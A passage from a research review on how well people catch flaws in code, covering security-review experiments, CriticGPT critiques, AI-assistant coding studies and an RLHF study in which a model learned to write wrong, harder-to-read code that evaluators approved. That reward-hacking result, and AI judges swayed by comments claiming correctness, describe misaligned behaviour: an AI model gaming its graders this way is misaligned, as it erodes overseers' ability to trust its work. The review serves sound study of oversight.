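The checklists came from a longer one that the OWASP foundation publishes for reviewers of web applications. Both included items that pointed to the two flaws. Participants had to mark each item as yes, no or irrelevant, and the review tool warned them about items they had skipped. Participants with a checklist still did not do significantly better than those who received only the instruction. A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others read the relevant item but lacked the knowledge to use it. For example, one participant with a checklist judged MD5 to be a good choice.

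The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the longer checklist. After adjustment for differences between participants, the odds of finding the logged password were about 1.3 times as high with the longer checklist as with the instruction alone, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.8. The comparison also doesn't cover giving a checklist to reviewers who have heard nothing else about security, a likely use in which it could work as a reminder.

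Other researchers have also found that mentioning security helps. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance programmers to review code that stores passwords and prompted half of them to consider security. The prompt significantly raised awareness of security, but almost half of all the participants still wanted to release the insecure code. Prompts also help people who write code. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) asked freelancers to write code that stores passwords, and 15 of the 22 who received a security prompt submitted secure code, compared with 5 of the 21 who did not.

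### When nobody mentions security

*Defying the Odds* (Andreina, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) concerns smart contracts on Solana, a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Smart contracts are programs that can hold and transfer digital money, so vulnerabilities in them can be very expensive. In one attack on a Solana smart contract, thieves exploited a missing check to take $325 million.

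The researchers wrote a contract for a small marketplace in the programming language Rust, split into three files of 60 to 140 lines, and paid 35 Solana developers $50 each to review it. They asked the developers to comment, suggest fixes and judge whether each file was ready to release, but never mentioned security.

Each file had a different kind of vulnerability:

- **Integer overflow.** A function sends the same number of tokens to every account on a list. It multiplies that number by the number of accounts and checks that the sender owns enough. The computer stores the total in 64 bits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ wraps around to 0. An attacker who sends 2⁶³ tokens to each of two accounts needs, according to the check, 0 tokens. The check passes and both accounts receive a fortune.
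- **Missing signature check.** The contract confirms that an item belongs to a certain user, but not that this user signed the transaction. An attacker can therefore accept a terrible offer on the owner's behalf.
- **Unchecked call.** The contract asks a partner's program how much a coupon is worth, but doesn't check which program it is calling. An attacker can supply a program that reports a value of millions of tokens.

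| Vulnerability | Found it | Felt confident about explaining and fixing this kind of flaw | Would release the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 4 | 23 | 26 |
| Missing signature check | 4 | 25 | 23 |
| Unchecked call | 2 | 18 | 24 |

All the figures are out of 35 participants, and the last column includes people who saw only minor risks in releasing the code. The file with the overflow contained a second overflow, and nobody found both. Only 7 participants found any vulnerability, and 29 would have released at least one flawed file.

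The rejection rate overstates how often developers found the planted vulnerabilities. The 35 developers made 105 decisions about files and rejected 32 times, or about 30%, but in 23 of those cases the developer had not found the planted vulnerability. Only 10 of the 105 reviews, just under 10%, identified it. False alarms were about as common as real finds: five people reported a vulnerability that didn't exist in the file with the missing signature check, and four did so in the file with the overflow.

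Andreina and colleagues had also added obviously bad style to the code, such as one-letter variable names and lines of more than 280 characters, and only five participants commented on any of it. Five participants mostly described what the code did, but excluding them only lowers the share who found nothing from 80% to 77%. The researchers also had to discard 20 of 55 submissions as spam. One submitter claimed 12 years of experience reviewing Solana contracts, when Solana was about three years old. The difficulty of recruiting careful reviewers online probably explains some of the low recall.

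The researchers ran an automated analysis of all 6,324 contracts in use on Solana in May 2023 and judged that 14 (0.2%) had the unchecked-call flaw, fewer than one would expect if contracts depended on reviewers like these. The analysis was deliberately cautious and may have missed some. A likely reason for the low number is Anchor, a framework that adds several of the necessary checks automatically. About 88% of the contracts in use that October were built with Anchor, and none of the 14 were.

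### Why reviewers miss vulnerabilities

Inattention is the easiest explanation to test, because a warning should correct it. In the vacation experiment, 46% of the people who had missed the SQL injection found it after a warning and a second reading, but only 13% of those who had missed the negative number did. Inattention seems to account for close to half of the misses on the SQL injection, a textbook flaw, and far fewer on the negative number, an unfamiliar one. Eight of the people who never found the negative number had looked for a vulnerability but said they mistook the functional bug for it.

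Reviewers' reasons for missing the two flaws in the registration code distinguish inattention from lack of knowledge more clearly. Among people who had heard that security mattered and got no checklist, those who missed the logged password mostly said that they had overlooked it, while those who missed the use of MD5, a weak hash function, mostly said that they lacked the knowledge or experience.

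*Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) used ten participants, most of them developers and testers, to test a tool that marks vulnerable lines. To explain a discrepancy in one test case, the researchers suggest that some flaws are so hard to recognise that people may not understand them even when the tool marks the line. Ten people are too few to show how common this is.

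But participants' own accounts of what they know are poor evidence. Of the Solana developers, 25 felt completely or fairly confident about the missing signature check, and 4 found it. They may have overrated themselves, or they may have known the flaw and not looked for it. The interviews partly support the second explanation, since six of the seven developers interviewed could confidently explain the flaw.

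Years of experience predict little. In the Solana experiment, the number of vulnerabilities a person found had almost no correlation with either years of reviewing Solana contracts or the number of contracts reviewed. With 35 participants, 28 of whom found nothing, the experiment could have detected only a strong correlation. In the vacation experiment, years of professional programming made no significant difference either, but reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code did. People who thought about vulnerabilities while writing code were also more likely to find the logged password in the registration code. Participants reported these habits themselves, and people who care about security may simply have both the habits and the skill.

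Some reviewers assume that security is somebody else's job. In the registration experiment, three of the participants who had been told nothing about security said detecting the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one expected "some separate security assessment". A Solana developer did not check for security mistakes because nobody had asked for an audit. Few participants gave this reason, though, and accepting responsibility doesn't seem to be enough. The freelancers who reviewed password storage for Danilova and colleagues said they felt responsible for security but didn't focus on it in their reviews.

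People who spent longer on the registration code were more likely to find the logged password, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither review time nor interruptions made a significant difference for MD5. This may be because a reader has to follow the password from the query to the log file but only has to recognise the name MD5. However, people might also have spent longer because they found something and wrote it up. The Solana developers took a median of about 52 minutes to review 320 lines, or roughly 370 lines an hour, more than twice the pace that Fagan recommended for inspections.

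### What a warned review can show about ordinary practice

Experiments that warn reviewers about security measure what reviewers can find more than what they usually find. For a team estimating how many vulnerabilities its usual reviews miss, the groups that were told nothing about security are a better guide, and their recall on individual flaws ranged from 3% to 65%. If reviewers find 21% of the flawed changes and raise no false alarms, the odds that a change is flawed are 0.79 times as high after it passes review as before, so the approved code is only a little safer than the submitted code.

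Some of the gain from a warning should carry over to real projects. A team can't tell reviewers that a change contains a vulnerability, as Braz and colleagues did in the vacation experiment, because it doesn't know which changes do. But it can ask every reviewer to look for security issues, which is all Braz and colleagues did in the registration experiment. It is less clear whether the request would keep working. Participants read it once and reviewed a single change. A programmer who sees it on every change for a year, when nearly all the changes are sound, may stop noticing it.

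Neither experiment shows how many false alarms came with the extra finds, because every version of the code had a vulnerability and the analyses counted only whether people found the planted ones. There may have been more false alarms, since the Berkeley reviewers who found more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones.

Adding reviewers also raises recall, but it helps much less if nobody is thinking about security. Suppose a team picks three reviewers at random from people like those in the registration experiment. The chance that at least one of them finds the logged password would be about 85% if all three have heard that security matters, and about 9% if none of them have. The gain from adding reviewers would probably be smaller in a real team, because colleagues tend to know the same flaws and overlook the same ones.

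Participants also had less at stake than someone whose own product might be attacked. Of the 522 people who opened the registration experiment, 357 didn't finish, and those who did may have been more interested in reviewing than most.

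## Experiments in which people judge whether model-written code works

In two studies from 2024, people judged code that a model had written, which the participants in the security experiments did not do. In one, OpenAI's contractors wrote down the bugs they found in ChatGPT's code, and AI critics reviewed the same code. In the other, university students approved or rejected a model's programs, and the researchers checked their verdicts against tests the students had not seen.

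### Contractors and AI critics on the same code

McAleese and colleagues recruited reviewers from the pool of contractors whose ratings trained ChatGPT. The code came from ChatGPT's answers, into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Each reviewer wrote a critique, a list of comments on what was wrong. ChatGPT and CriticGPT also wrote critiques. ChatGPT was only prompted to do so, while CriticGPT was a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to write critiques that contractors rated highly.

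Another contractor then compared four critiques of the same code against a description of the inserted bug. The contractors did not know who or what had written each critique, and none of them rated their own work.

Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues show the detection rates in a bar chart, but neither their text nor OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the exact rates.

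The bug selection should have favoured the people, because it filtered out some bugs that AI critics found easy but none that people found easy. CriticGPT did have one advantage, because it had trained on code in which the same pool of contractors had inserted bugs in the same way. But ChatGPT, which hadn't had that training, also caught far more bugs than the contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues read through the contractors' critiques and offer three reasons for the gap, in order of importance:

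1. Contractors made fewer comments, and so named fewer bugs.
2. Some tasks required knowledge that the contractors lacked, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the inserted bugs were simply hard to spot.

If that order is right, much of the gap does not come from limits on what people can see. OpenAI could probably have narrowed it by paying contractors to list more of their suspicions, though this would have produced more false alarms. Matching tasks to people who knew the relevant library would probably have helped too. McAleese and colleagues think people who would outperform these models could surely be found. They argue that their contractors are still the right comparison, because contractors like these supplied the ratings that trained ChatGPT.

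### Bugs that graders had already caught

The second set of code contained the natural bugs that graders had caught during ordinary training work. Here the critics' lead was smaller.

| Critiques compared | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
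| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval, but all three figures would still be clearly above 50% if the intervals were twice as wide. The headline figure of 63% causes some confusion because McAleese and colleagues use it in their abstract for CriticGPT against people, while OpenAI uses it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both are correct, since the two results are almost identical.

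The 63% is based on raters' scores for the overall quality of each critique, so it is not a detection rate. Raters were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided trivial complaints. A critique could score higher on those grounds without finding an extra bug.

### Contractors who start from a critic's comments

Some contractors started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They most often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own.

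Teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, meaning that they were less likely to leave out a clear and severe problem. They were not more comprehensive than CriticGPT by itself. Contractors alone made the fewest trivial complaints and reported the fewest bugs that did not exist. The teams made more of both kinds of error, CriticGPT alone made more than the teams, and ChatGPT made the most. So the people in the teams mainly removed some of CriticGPT's mistakes and seldom found problems it had missed.

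CriticGPT's review of the `/safedir` function included a useful comment about the path check. It also included a warning that opening the file in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which is the kind of comment that needs filtering out. McAleese and colleagues concede that the review overstated the other problems in that code.

OpenAI's researchers can also adjust how many problems the critic reports. Their program generates 28 versions of a critique, scores them with a reward model, and adds a bonus for each passage that a version flags as a problem. A larger bonus yields critiques that identify more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Whatever the bonus, people working with the critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than the critic alone did at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody knows which bonus would produce the best ratings for training a model, but OpenAI reports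 that its trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a bug that the critic made up.

### Second looks, and problems too hard for the critic

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on many ChatGPT answers that an initial grader had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor graded "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much only 6% of the time.

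Most of these answers weren't code, so the figures are weak evidence about programming. They also aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. Some of the difference therefore comes from which answers the critic picked, and some may come from contractors who believed a mistaken critique.

A less publicised experiment measured directly whether contractors judge code correctly. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt difficult problems like those in programming contests, repeating each one until they had a solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the same pool saw both solutions, with an AI critique of each, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code.

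Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect they failed to help because the model had needed many attempts to solve each problem, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version. Still, the result suggests a limit on how much a critic can help. The critics did well on bugs that a person had inserted or noticed, but much less well on mistakes that a model of similar ability made because the problem was too hard for it, the kind graders most need help with.

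### Training a model on what graders approve

McAleese and colleagues did not have the resources to test whether graders' mistakes carry over into a model trained on their ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on a smaller scale in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

For the programming part of their study, Wen and colleagues used APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, each with a written description, a reference solution and, on average, 34 tests. They counted a program as correct if it passed every test. They trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small model for writing code, to imitate the reference solutions and kept a copy for comparison. Then they trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

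That step needs a reward, ideally from people's ratings, but there were too few ratings of programs to train a reward model. So Wen and colleagues ran a pilot study of how their evaluators judged code, and found that the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle and 0 if it didn't. The simplest tests were the ones that the starting model's programs passed most often.

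This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with the verdicts, so whether a program passed two easy tests predicted people's opinion of it better than whether it worked.

The evaluators were ten students, mostly of computer science or electronic engineering, all with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 and dropped those who cheated or wrote careless tests during a trial. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs, but couldn't copy it into a chatbot. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they never saw the same puzzle twice.

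| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False acceptances, on wrong programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The evaluators' recall fell from about 0.70 to 0.52, and their overall error rate came close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that rate doesn't come from a change in which puzzles the model failed.

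The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten still made more errors on them. The evidence is limited because there were so few evaluators, and the increase in errors was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### How approval can rise while correctness doesn't

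Graders approve some wrong programs along with correct ones, so their approval rate can rise even if the model gets no better at programming. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are correct, and graders approve 32 of those. At the pre-training false acceptance rate of about 30%, they also approve 18 of the 60 wrong programs, for a total of 50. If training leaves the number of correct programs at 40 but raises the false acceptance rate to 48%, graders approve 29 wrong programs and the total becomes 61. A developer who watches only the approval rate sees a gain of 11 points.

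Such an outcome is likely in this experiment because a program that passes the two simplest tests gets the same reward as one that passes all 34. Training therefore discourages programs that fail on easy inputs, but it does not favor fully correct programs over those that handle only easy inputs.

One of the puzzles shows how little it can take to satisfy a grader. People are queuing for cinema tickets that cost 25 roubles, and each has a single note of 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money. The program must say whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and always give the right change. Here is a wrong solution, written as an illustration and not taken from the experiment:

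```python
def can_serve_everyone(notes):
    till = 0
    for note in notes:
        change = note - 25
        if change > till:
            return False
        till = till + 25
    return True
```

The function tracks how much money is in the till. For each customer, it works out the change, stops if the till holds less than that, and otherwise adds the ticket price. It ignores which notes the clerk has.

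| Notes in the queue | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no | no |
| 25, 25, 50 | yes | yes |
| 25, 100 | no | no |
| 25, 50, 50 | no | yes, wrongly |

In the last case, the clerk gives the only 25-rouble note to the second customer and has just a 50 when the third needs 25 in change. A grader who tries only the first three queues would have no reason to reject the function, and the average evaluator in the pilot tried fewer than three.

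Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for passing all of a puzzle's tests. Correctness improved, and false acceptances rose much less than with the weaker reward. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding the model for what graders check rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### What the trained model's code looked like

Wen and colleagues compared the programs with the evaluators' tests and comments, and describe three changes. One is that the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The model had trained only on the two simplest tests for each puzzle and had never seen the evaluators' tests, but these were evidently similar enough to the ones it trained on.

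The trained model's code was also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more loops and branches. On one puzzle, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, but its structure was clear enough for evaluators to see, by reading it, that it didn't handle one of the conditions. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the tests. Evaluators struggled to follow it and relied on three tests of their own. It passed all three, so they accepted it.

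The trained model made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding these errors would improve a program that was otherwise correct, but in a wrong program it removes the clue that would have led an evaluator to reject it.

The researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed easy tests and didn't penalize it for unreadable ones. The experiment doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, despite the claim in the paper's title that models learn to mislead people. The researchers stress that the effect is unintended.

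The evaluators also stated how confident they were, and after training they more often called wrong programs correct with 75% confidence. This increase is hard to interpret because the pay scheme gave them little reason to admit doubt. A right verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong verdict paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" paid $2. Someone who thought a program was 60% likely to be correct could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty, $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating the answers as true probabilities.

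### What people prefer when nobody asks whether the code works

Many ratings of code come from users who pick the better of two answers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) studied about 500 such choices in each of three settings: completions in a code editor, answers in a chat, and edits to highlighted code. The study had 13 AI judges choose between the same pairs to see whether they could predict people's choices. It didn't measure which code was correct.

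Even the best judges agreed with people only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. People also disagreed with each other. When several other people chose on 30 examples from each setting, the majority sided with the original user 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat answers and 67% for edits. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that a single user's choice is a noisy signal even of what other programmers would like.

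To find out what drove the choices, Mittal and colleagues had a model compare the answers in each pair on qualities such as clarity or error handling, then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much weight each quality had. In completions and edits, developers cared more than the AI judges about explicit, clear code. In completions, they gave less weight than the judges to functional and logical correctness. In chats, they cared less about long explanations and more about details specific to their problem.

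These choices are reasonable, since users know their own project and clear code is easier to repair. But they are therefore weak evidence that the code works, and a model trained on them may learn to write code that looks clearer but has no fewer mistakes.

The preference for clarity seems to conflict with the results of Wen and colleagues, in which a model that wrote more tangled code won more approval. The different task probably explains this. Their evaluators judged only whether a program worked, one program at a time, with no clearer alternative for comparison. When they couldn't follow a program, they turned to tests, which it passed.

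Having models grade the code wouldn't remove such biases. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), AI judges rated code in five programming languages more favourably when it had longer variable names, comments declaring it correct or claims of authority. Some judges rejected a faulty program but accepted it after the researchers added one of these features.

### How far the results of 2024 still apply

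Both experiments used short, standalone pieces of code. The average answer in OpenAI's training data was 300 to 400 tokens (words or parts of words), or perhaps a few dozen lines. Longer programs would give graders more to read and have more places where a bug could be, so graders' recall on whole projects is unlikely to be higher unless they know the project well.

Time limits matter more for the students than for the contractors. The students used about nine of their ten minutes, so some would probably have caught more with more time. But extra time doesn't seem to be enough, since contractors who took fifty minutes and could run the code still found far fewer inserted bugs than the critics did.

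It is less clear how professional programmers would do, because Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different abilities. Experienced programmers would probably write more thorough tests, and a reward based on their habits would be harder to satisfy with wrong code. Wen and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to other kinds of task because people's judgement has weaknesses there too. That makes the direction of the effect plausible but doesn't tell us its size. Their reward was also modelled directly on how the evaluators worked, whereas a reward model trained on thousands of ratings would learn graders' habits less exactly, along with much else. The 18-point rise in false acceptances may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

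The models are the most dated part of both studies. Newer ones can write better critiques, which help people find mistakes, but also better code, whose mistakes can be harder to find. OpenAI observed in 2024 that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for trainers to notice. If that trend continued, graders would see fewer flawed answers but catch a smaller share of them. AI critics have improved while unaided contractors presumably have not, so repeating the comparison would probably show a wider gap between them, at least on short code.

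The amount of code has also grown. In December 2025, Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more than people can thoroughly oversee, and argued for automated review as one of several safeguards. The contractors in the 2024 teams could spend most of an hour on a short answer and decide comment by comment whether the critic was right. Someone responsible for thousands of lines a day can't do that, and may have to accept or ignore most of the critic's comments.

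## Experiments in which programmers write code with an AI assistant

The graders in the previous experiments judged finished code. Programmers who work with an assistant also ask for the code, decide what to keep and mix it with their own. To study them, researchers usually set everyone the same tasks, let only some people use an assistant, and look for flaws in the code everyone submits. Each flaw is a mistake that the model or the programmer made and the programmer didn't catch. These experiments therefore measure the quality of the final code, and only indirectly how often people miss flaws in a model's suggestions.

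### Five tasks with a security trap

Perry and colleagues, who devised the `/safedir` task, recruited 47 people: 31 undergraduates, 9 graduate students and 7 professionals. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained largely on public code. Participants typed requests in a separate panel and could copy the answers into their code. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours. All participants were told that the problems were "security-related", so the conditions resemble a review in which people are warned about security more than they resemble ordinary work.

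The experiment had six tasks, but the researchers dropped one because its wording was too vague. Two raters graded each answer to the other five. The table gives the number of fully secure answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Language | Secure, with assistant (33 people) | Secure, without (14 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
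| Sign a message | Python | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| Open files only inside `/safedir` | Python | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Write a number as text, with commas | C | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

On the encryption task, participants with the AI assistant more often used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. They were also less likely to include an authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect that someone has altered the message. One participant submitted code from the assistant that used a sound encryption method but returned the encrypted text without its tag.

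The signing method needs a secret random number for each signature, and anyone who can predict that number can work out the signing key. The model's code tended to use libraries with unsafe randomness, some of which carry a warning in their documentation. One participant got such code from the model, fixed a missing import, wrote tests that it signed messages correctly, and handed it in. The tests passed because the flaw doesn't affect whether signing works.

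On the database task, the model's queries were often open to SQL injection. The C task gave mixed results. The model kept answering in JavaScript or Go there, and no participant pasted the model's output directly into the solution.

### Whether the code was less secure

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, and 19% of its answers were fully secure overall, compared with 31% of the other group's. About 30% of each group had taken a security class, so their training was similar. The recordings also suggest that the assistant contributed to insecure answers. On the `/safedir` task, 73% of the assisted group made the symbolic-link mistake with the model involved, and 15% made it without the model.

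The statistical evidence in Perry and colleagues' paper is weaker than its abstract implies. They report a significant difference on each of the four tasks, but they tested a different outcome on each. These were the share of insecure answers for encryption (p = 0.017), the share of secure answers for signing (p = 0.039), the handling of symbolic links for the file task (p = 0.019), and the share of answers open to SQL injection for the database task (p = 0.041). A p-value of 0.04 means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 4% of the time if the assistant made no difference.

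Applying the same kind of test to the fully secure answers in the table gives p-values of about 0.13 for encryption, 0.17 for the file task and 0.38 for the database task. Only signing stays below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only four people in the whole experiment solved that task securely. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for signing.

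The paper also reports the database result inconsistently. According to its text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the unassisted group wrote code open to SQL injection. In its table of results, however, the share of insecure answers in the unassisted group is 21%. If the table is right, the p-value for the difference between the groups is about 0.3.

Perry and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate the assistant's effect while controlling for security training, student status and years of programming. Over all five tasks, the odds of a secure answer with the assistant were about half the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is roughly 0.28 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no effect (p = 0.056). Not having taken a security class lowered the odds by about the same amount. The regression counts some partially secure answers as secure, depending on the task.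 This is a reasonable choice, but it is another one that could change a borderline result.

The experiment makes it fairly likely that the assistant led the participants to write less secure code, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. It also provides little evidence about experienced programmers, because 40 of the 47 participants were students.

### Experiments that found little difference

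Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 participants, nearly all of them students, two weeks to write a shopping list in the programming language C. They had to complete 11 functions that add, remove, print or save items. Half had an assistant built on OpenAI's code-cushman-001 model, which proposed code in the editor as they typed. C leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and many serious vulnerabilities come from mistakes in doing so. Here is a simple version of one of the functions, written as an illustration:

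```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f price ea",
            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

The function writes an item's quantity, name and price as text into `str`, a place in memory reserved by another part of the program. The assignment set the limit at 100 characters. If a user stores an item with a 500-character name, `sprintf` writes past the end of the reserved memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take it over. Using `snprintf` instead fixes this because it stops at a given length. One second-year student submitted a function of this kind exactly as the model had suggested it. It passed the basic tests but had three flaws, two of them severe.

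Three of the researchers read every submission without knowing which group it came from, which took 66 person-hours. To find out whether the assistant made code worse by more than an acceptable margin, they used a "non-inferiority" test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than the old one. An ordinary test looks for a difference, and failing to find one in a small sample proves little. They set the margin at a 10% higher rate of severe flaws in the assisted group, and call that choice a value judgement. The test ruled out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

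Those results count severe flaws per line of code, and the assisted group did slightly better on that measure. It did slightly worse per function, averaging 2.21 severe flaws in each function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for the other group. The assisted group wrote longer programs, which lowers the number of flaws per line without removing any flaws. It also finished more functions, and its compiling functions contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 in the other group's. A project that used all of the assisted group's code would therefore have more flaws to find, even though the code was of about the same quality.

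*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) studied GitHub's Copilot, which proposes code in the editor and at the time used a version of OpenAI's Codex model. The 25 participants, 23 of them students, each solved one C problem with Copilot and another without it, and all knew that they should write secure code. One problem was to write a sign-in function. The other, which proved harder, was to write a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file.

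The score is the percentage of a fixed list of possible vulnerabilities that a solution avoided. On the sign-in problem, the median was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder problem, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Solutions to the harder problem averaged 5.2 flaws with Copilot and 6.0 without, out of 12 possible. These averages come from the 10 people with Copilot and 8 without whose solutions worked well enough to count.

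The abstract presents this as a benefit of Copilot on harder problems, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.36). The researchers also noticed only after the study began that one problem was much harder, and adapted their analysis. Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a problem settle for any solution that works, while Copilot's suggestions remain just as secure. This explanation is plausible, but a study of 18 people is too small to confirm it.

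The participants in these three experiments were mostly students, but Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. Each completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and one without any AI tool. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other to read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account with the owner's permission. Both depend on security libraries that programmers often misuse, for example by configuring the connection to trust any certificate, which lets an attacker pose as the server. Copilot helped people produce working code, but it didn't make their use of the libraries significantly more secure.

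### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Assistant | Work | Security result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | five short tasks in three languages | 19% of answers secure with it, 31% without |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | code-cushman-001 | one C program over two weeks | similar rates of severe flaws |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot, based on Codex | two C problems | no significant difference |
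| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot, running GPT-4o | two Java tasks with security libraries | no significant difference |

Perry and colleagues describe code-cushman-001 as less powerful than the model they used, but the more powerful model came with the worse result, so model ability doesn't explain the pattern.

The type of task probably matters more. In the encryption and signing tasks, a programmer has to choose a method or library, and a good choice avoids most of the danger. People without an assistant had to search for a method or library, which could lead them to documentation with warnings. Perry and colleagues suggest that assisted participants may have searched the web less. In C, most of the flaws were missing checks, such as a check that memory exists before the program uses it. Students forgot these checks with or without a model, and a web search for how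 to write the function might not have reminded them.

The C task was the only one in the Stanford experiment on which the assisted group didn't do worse than the unassisted group. But nobody pasted the model's C code directly into a solution, so the result may only mean that people made little use of the assistant on that task.

The studies also define security differently. An assistant that adds one flaw to otherwise good answers would look harmful in a study that counts fully secure answers, but nearly harmless in one that counts flaws per line. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) calls the findings in this field fragmented and argues that inconsistent methods cause some of the disagreement. It proposes giving people and models identical exercises and checking the results automatically.

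Chance may explain some of the remaining disagreement among the studies, whose results conflict less than their abstracts suggest. The Stanford study's confidence interval runs from a large harm to no effect, and the other samples were too small to rule out a moderate harm on tasks like encryption.

### Whether assistants make people overconfident

Perry and colleagues also claim that people with an assistant were more confident that their code was secure. After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. The assisted group's average was higher on every task. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

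The 2.0 in that last comparison appears to be the average of only two ratings, since the paper's own table shows that only two people without an assistant wrote insecure encryption code. The paper gives no significance tests for the ratings, which also come from different people. One person's 4 may be another's 3, and with only 14 people in the unassisted group, random assignment may not even out differences in how people use the scale. The difference runs in the same direction on all five tasks, which is some evidence that it is real, though the same people rated all five.

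Higher confidence is a problem only if it is unjustified. In the study by Asare and colleagues, people who had Copilot for the harder problem were generally more confident in the security of their solutions than people without it, and their solutions scored somewhat better, so their confidence could have been justified. On the easier problem, participants' ratings showed no clear relation to their scores. Across both problems, participants rated their solutions 4 or 5 for correctness 82% of the time and for security 58% of the time, so they were less sure about security.

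Many of the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure, although they knew that the researchers would evaluate its security. This is good evidence that professional programmers overrate the security of their code, but weaker evidence that assistants are the cause, since the Solana developers who reviewed human-written contracts were overconfident too.

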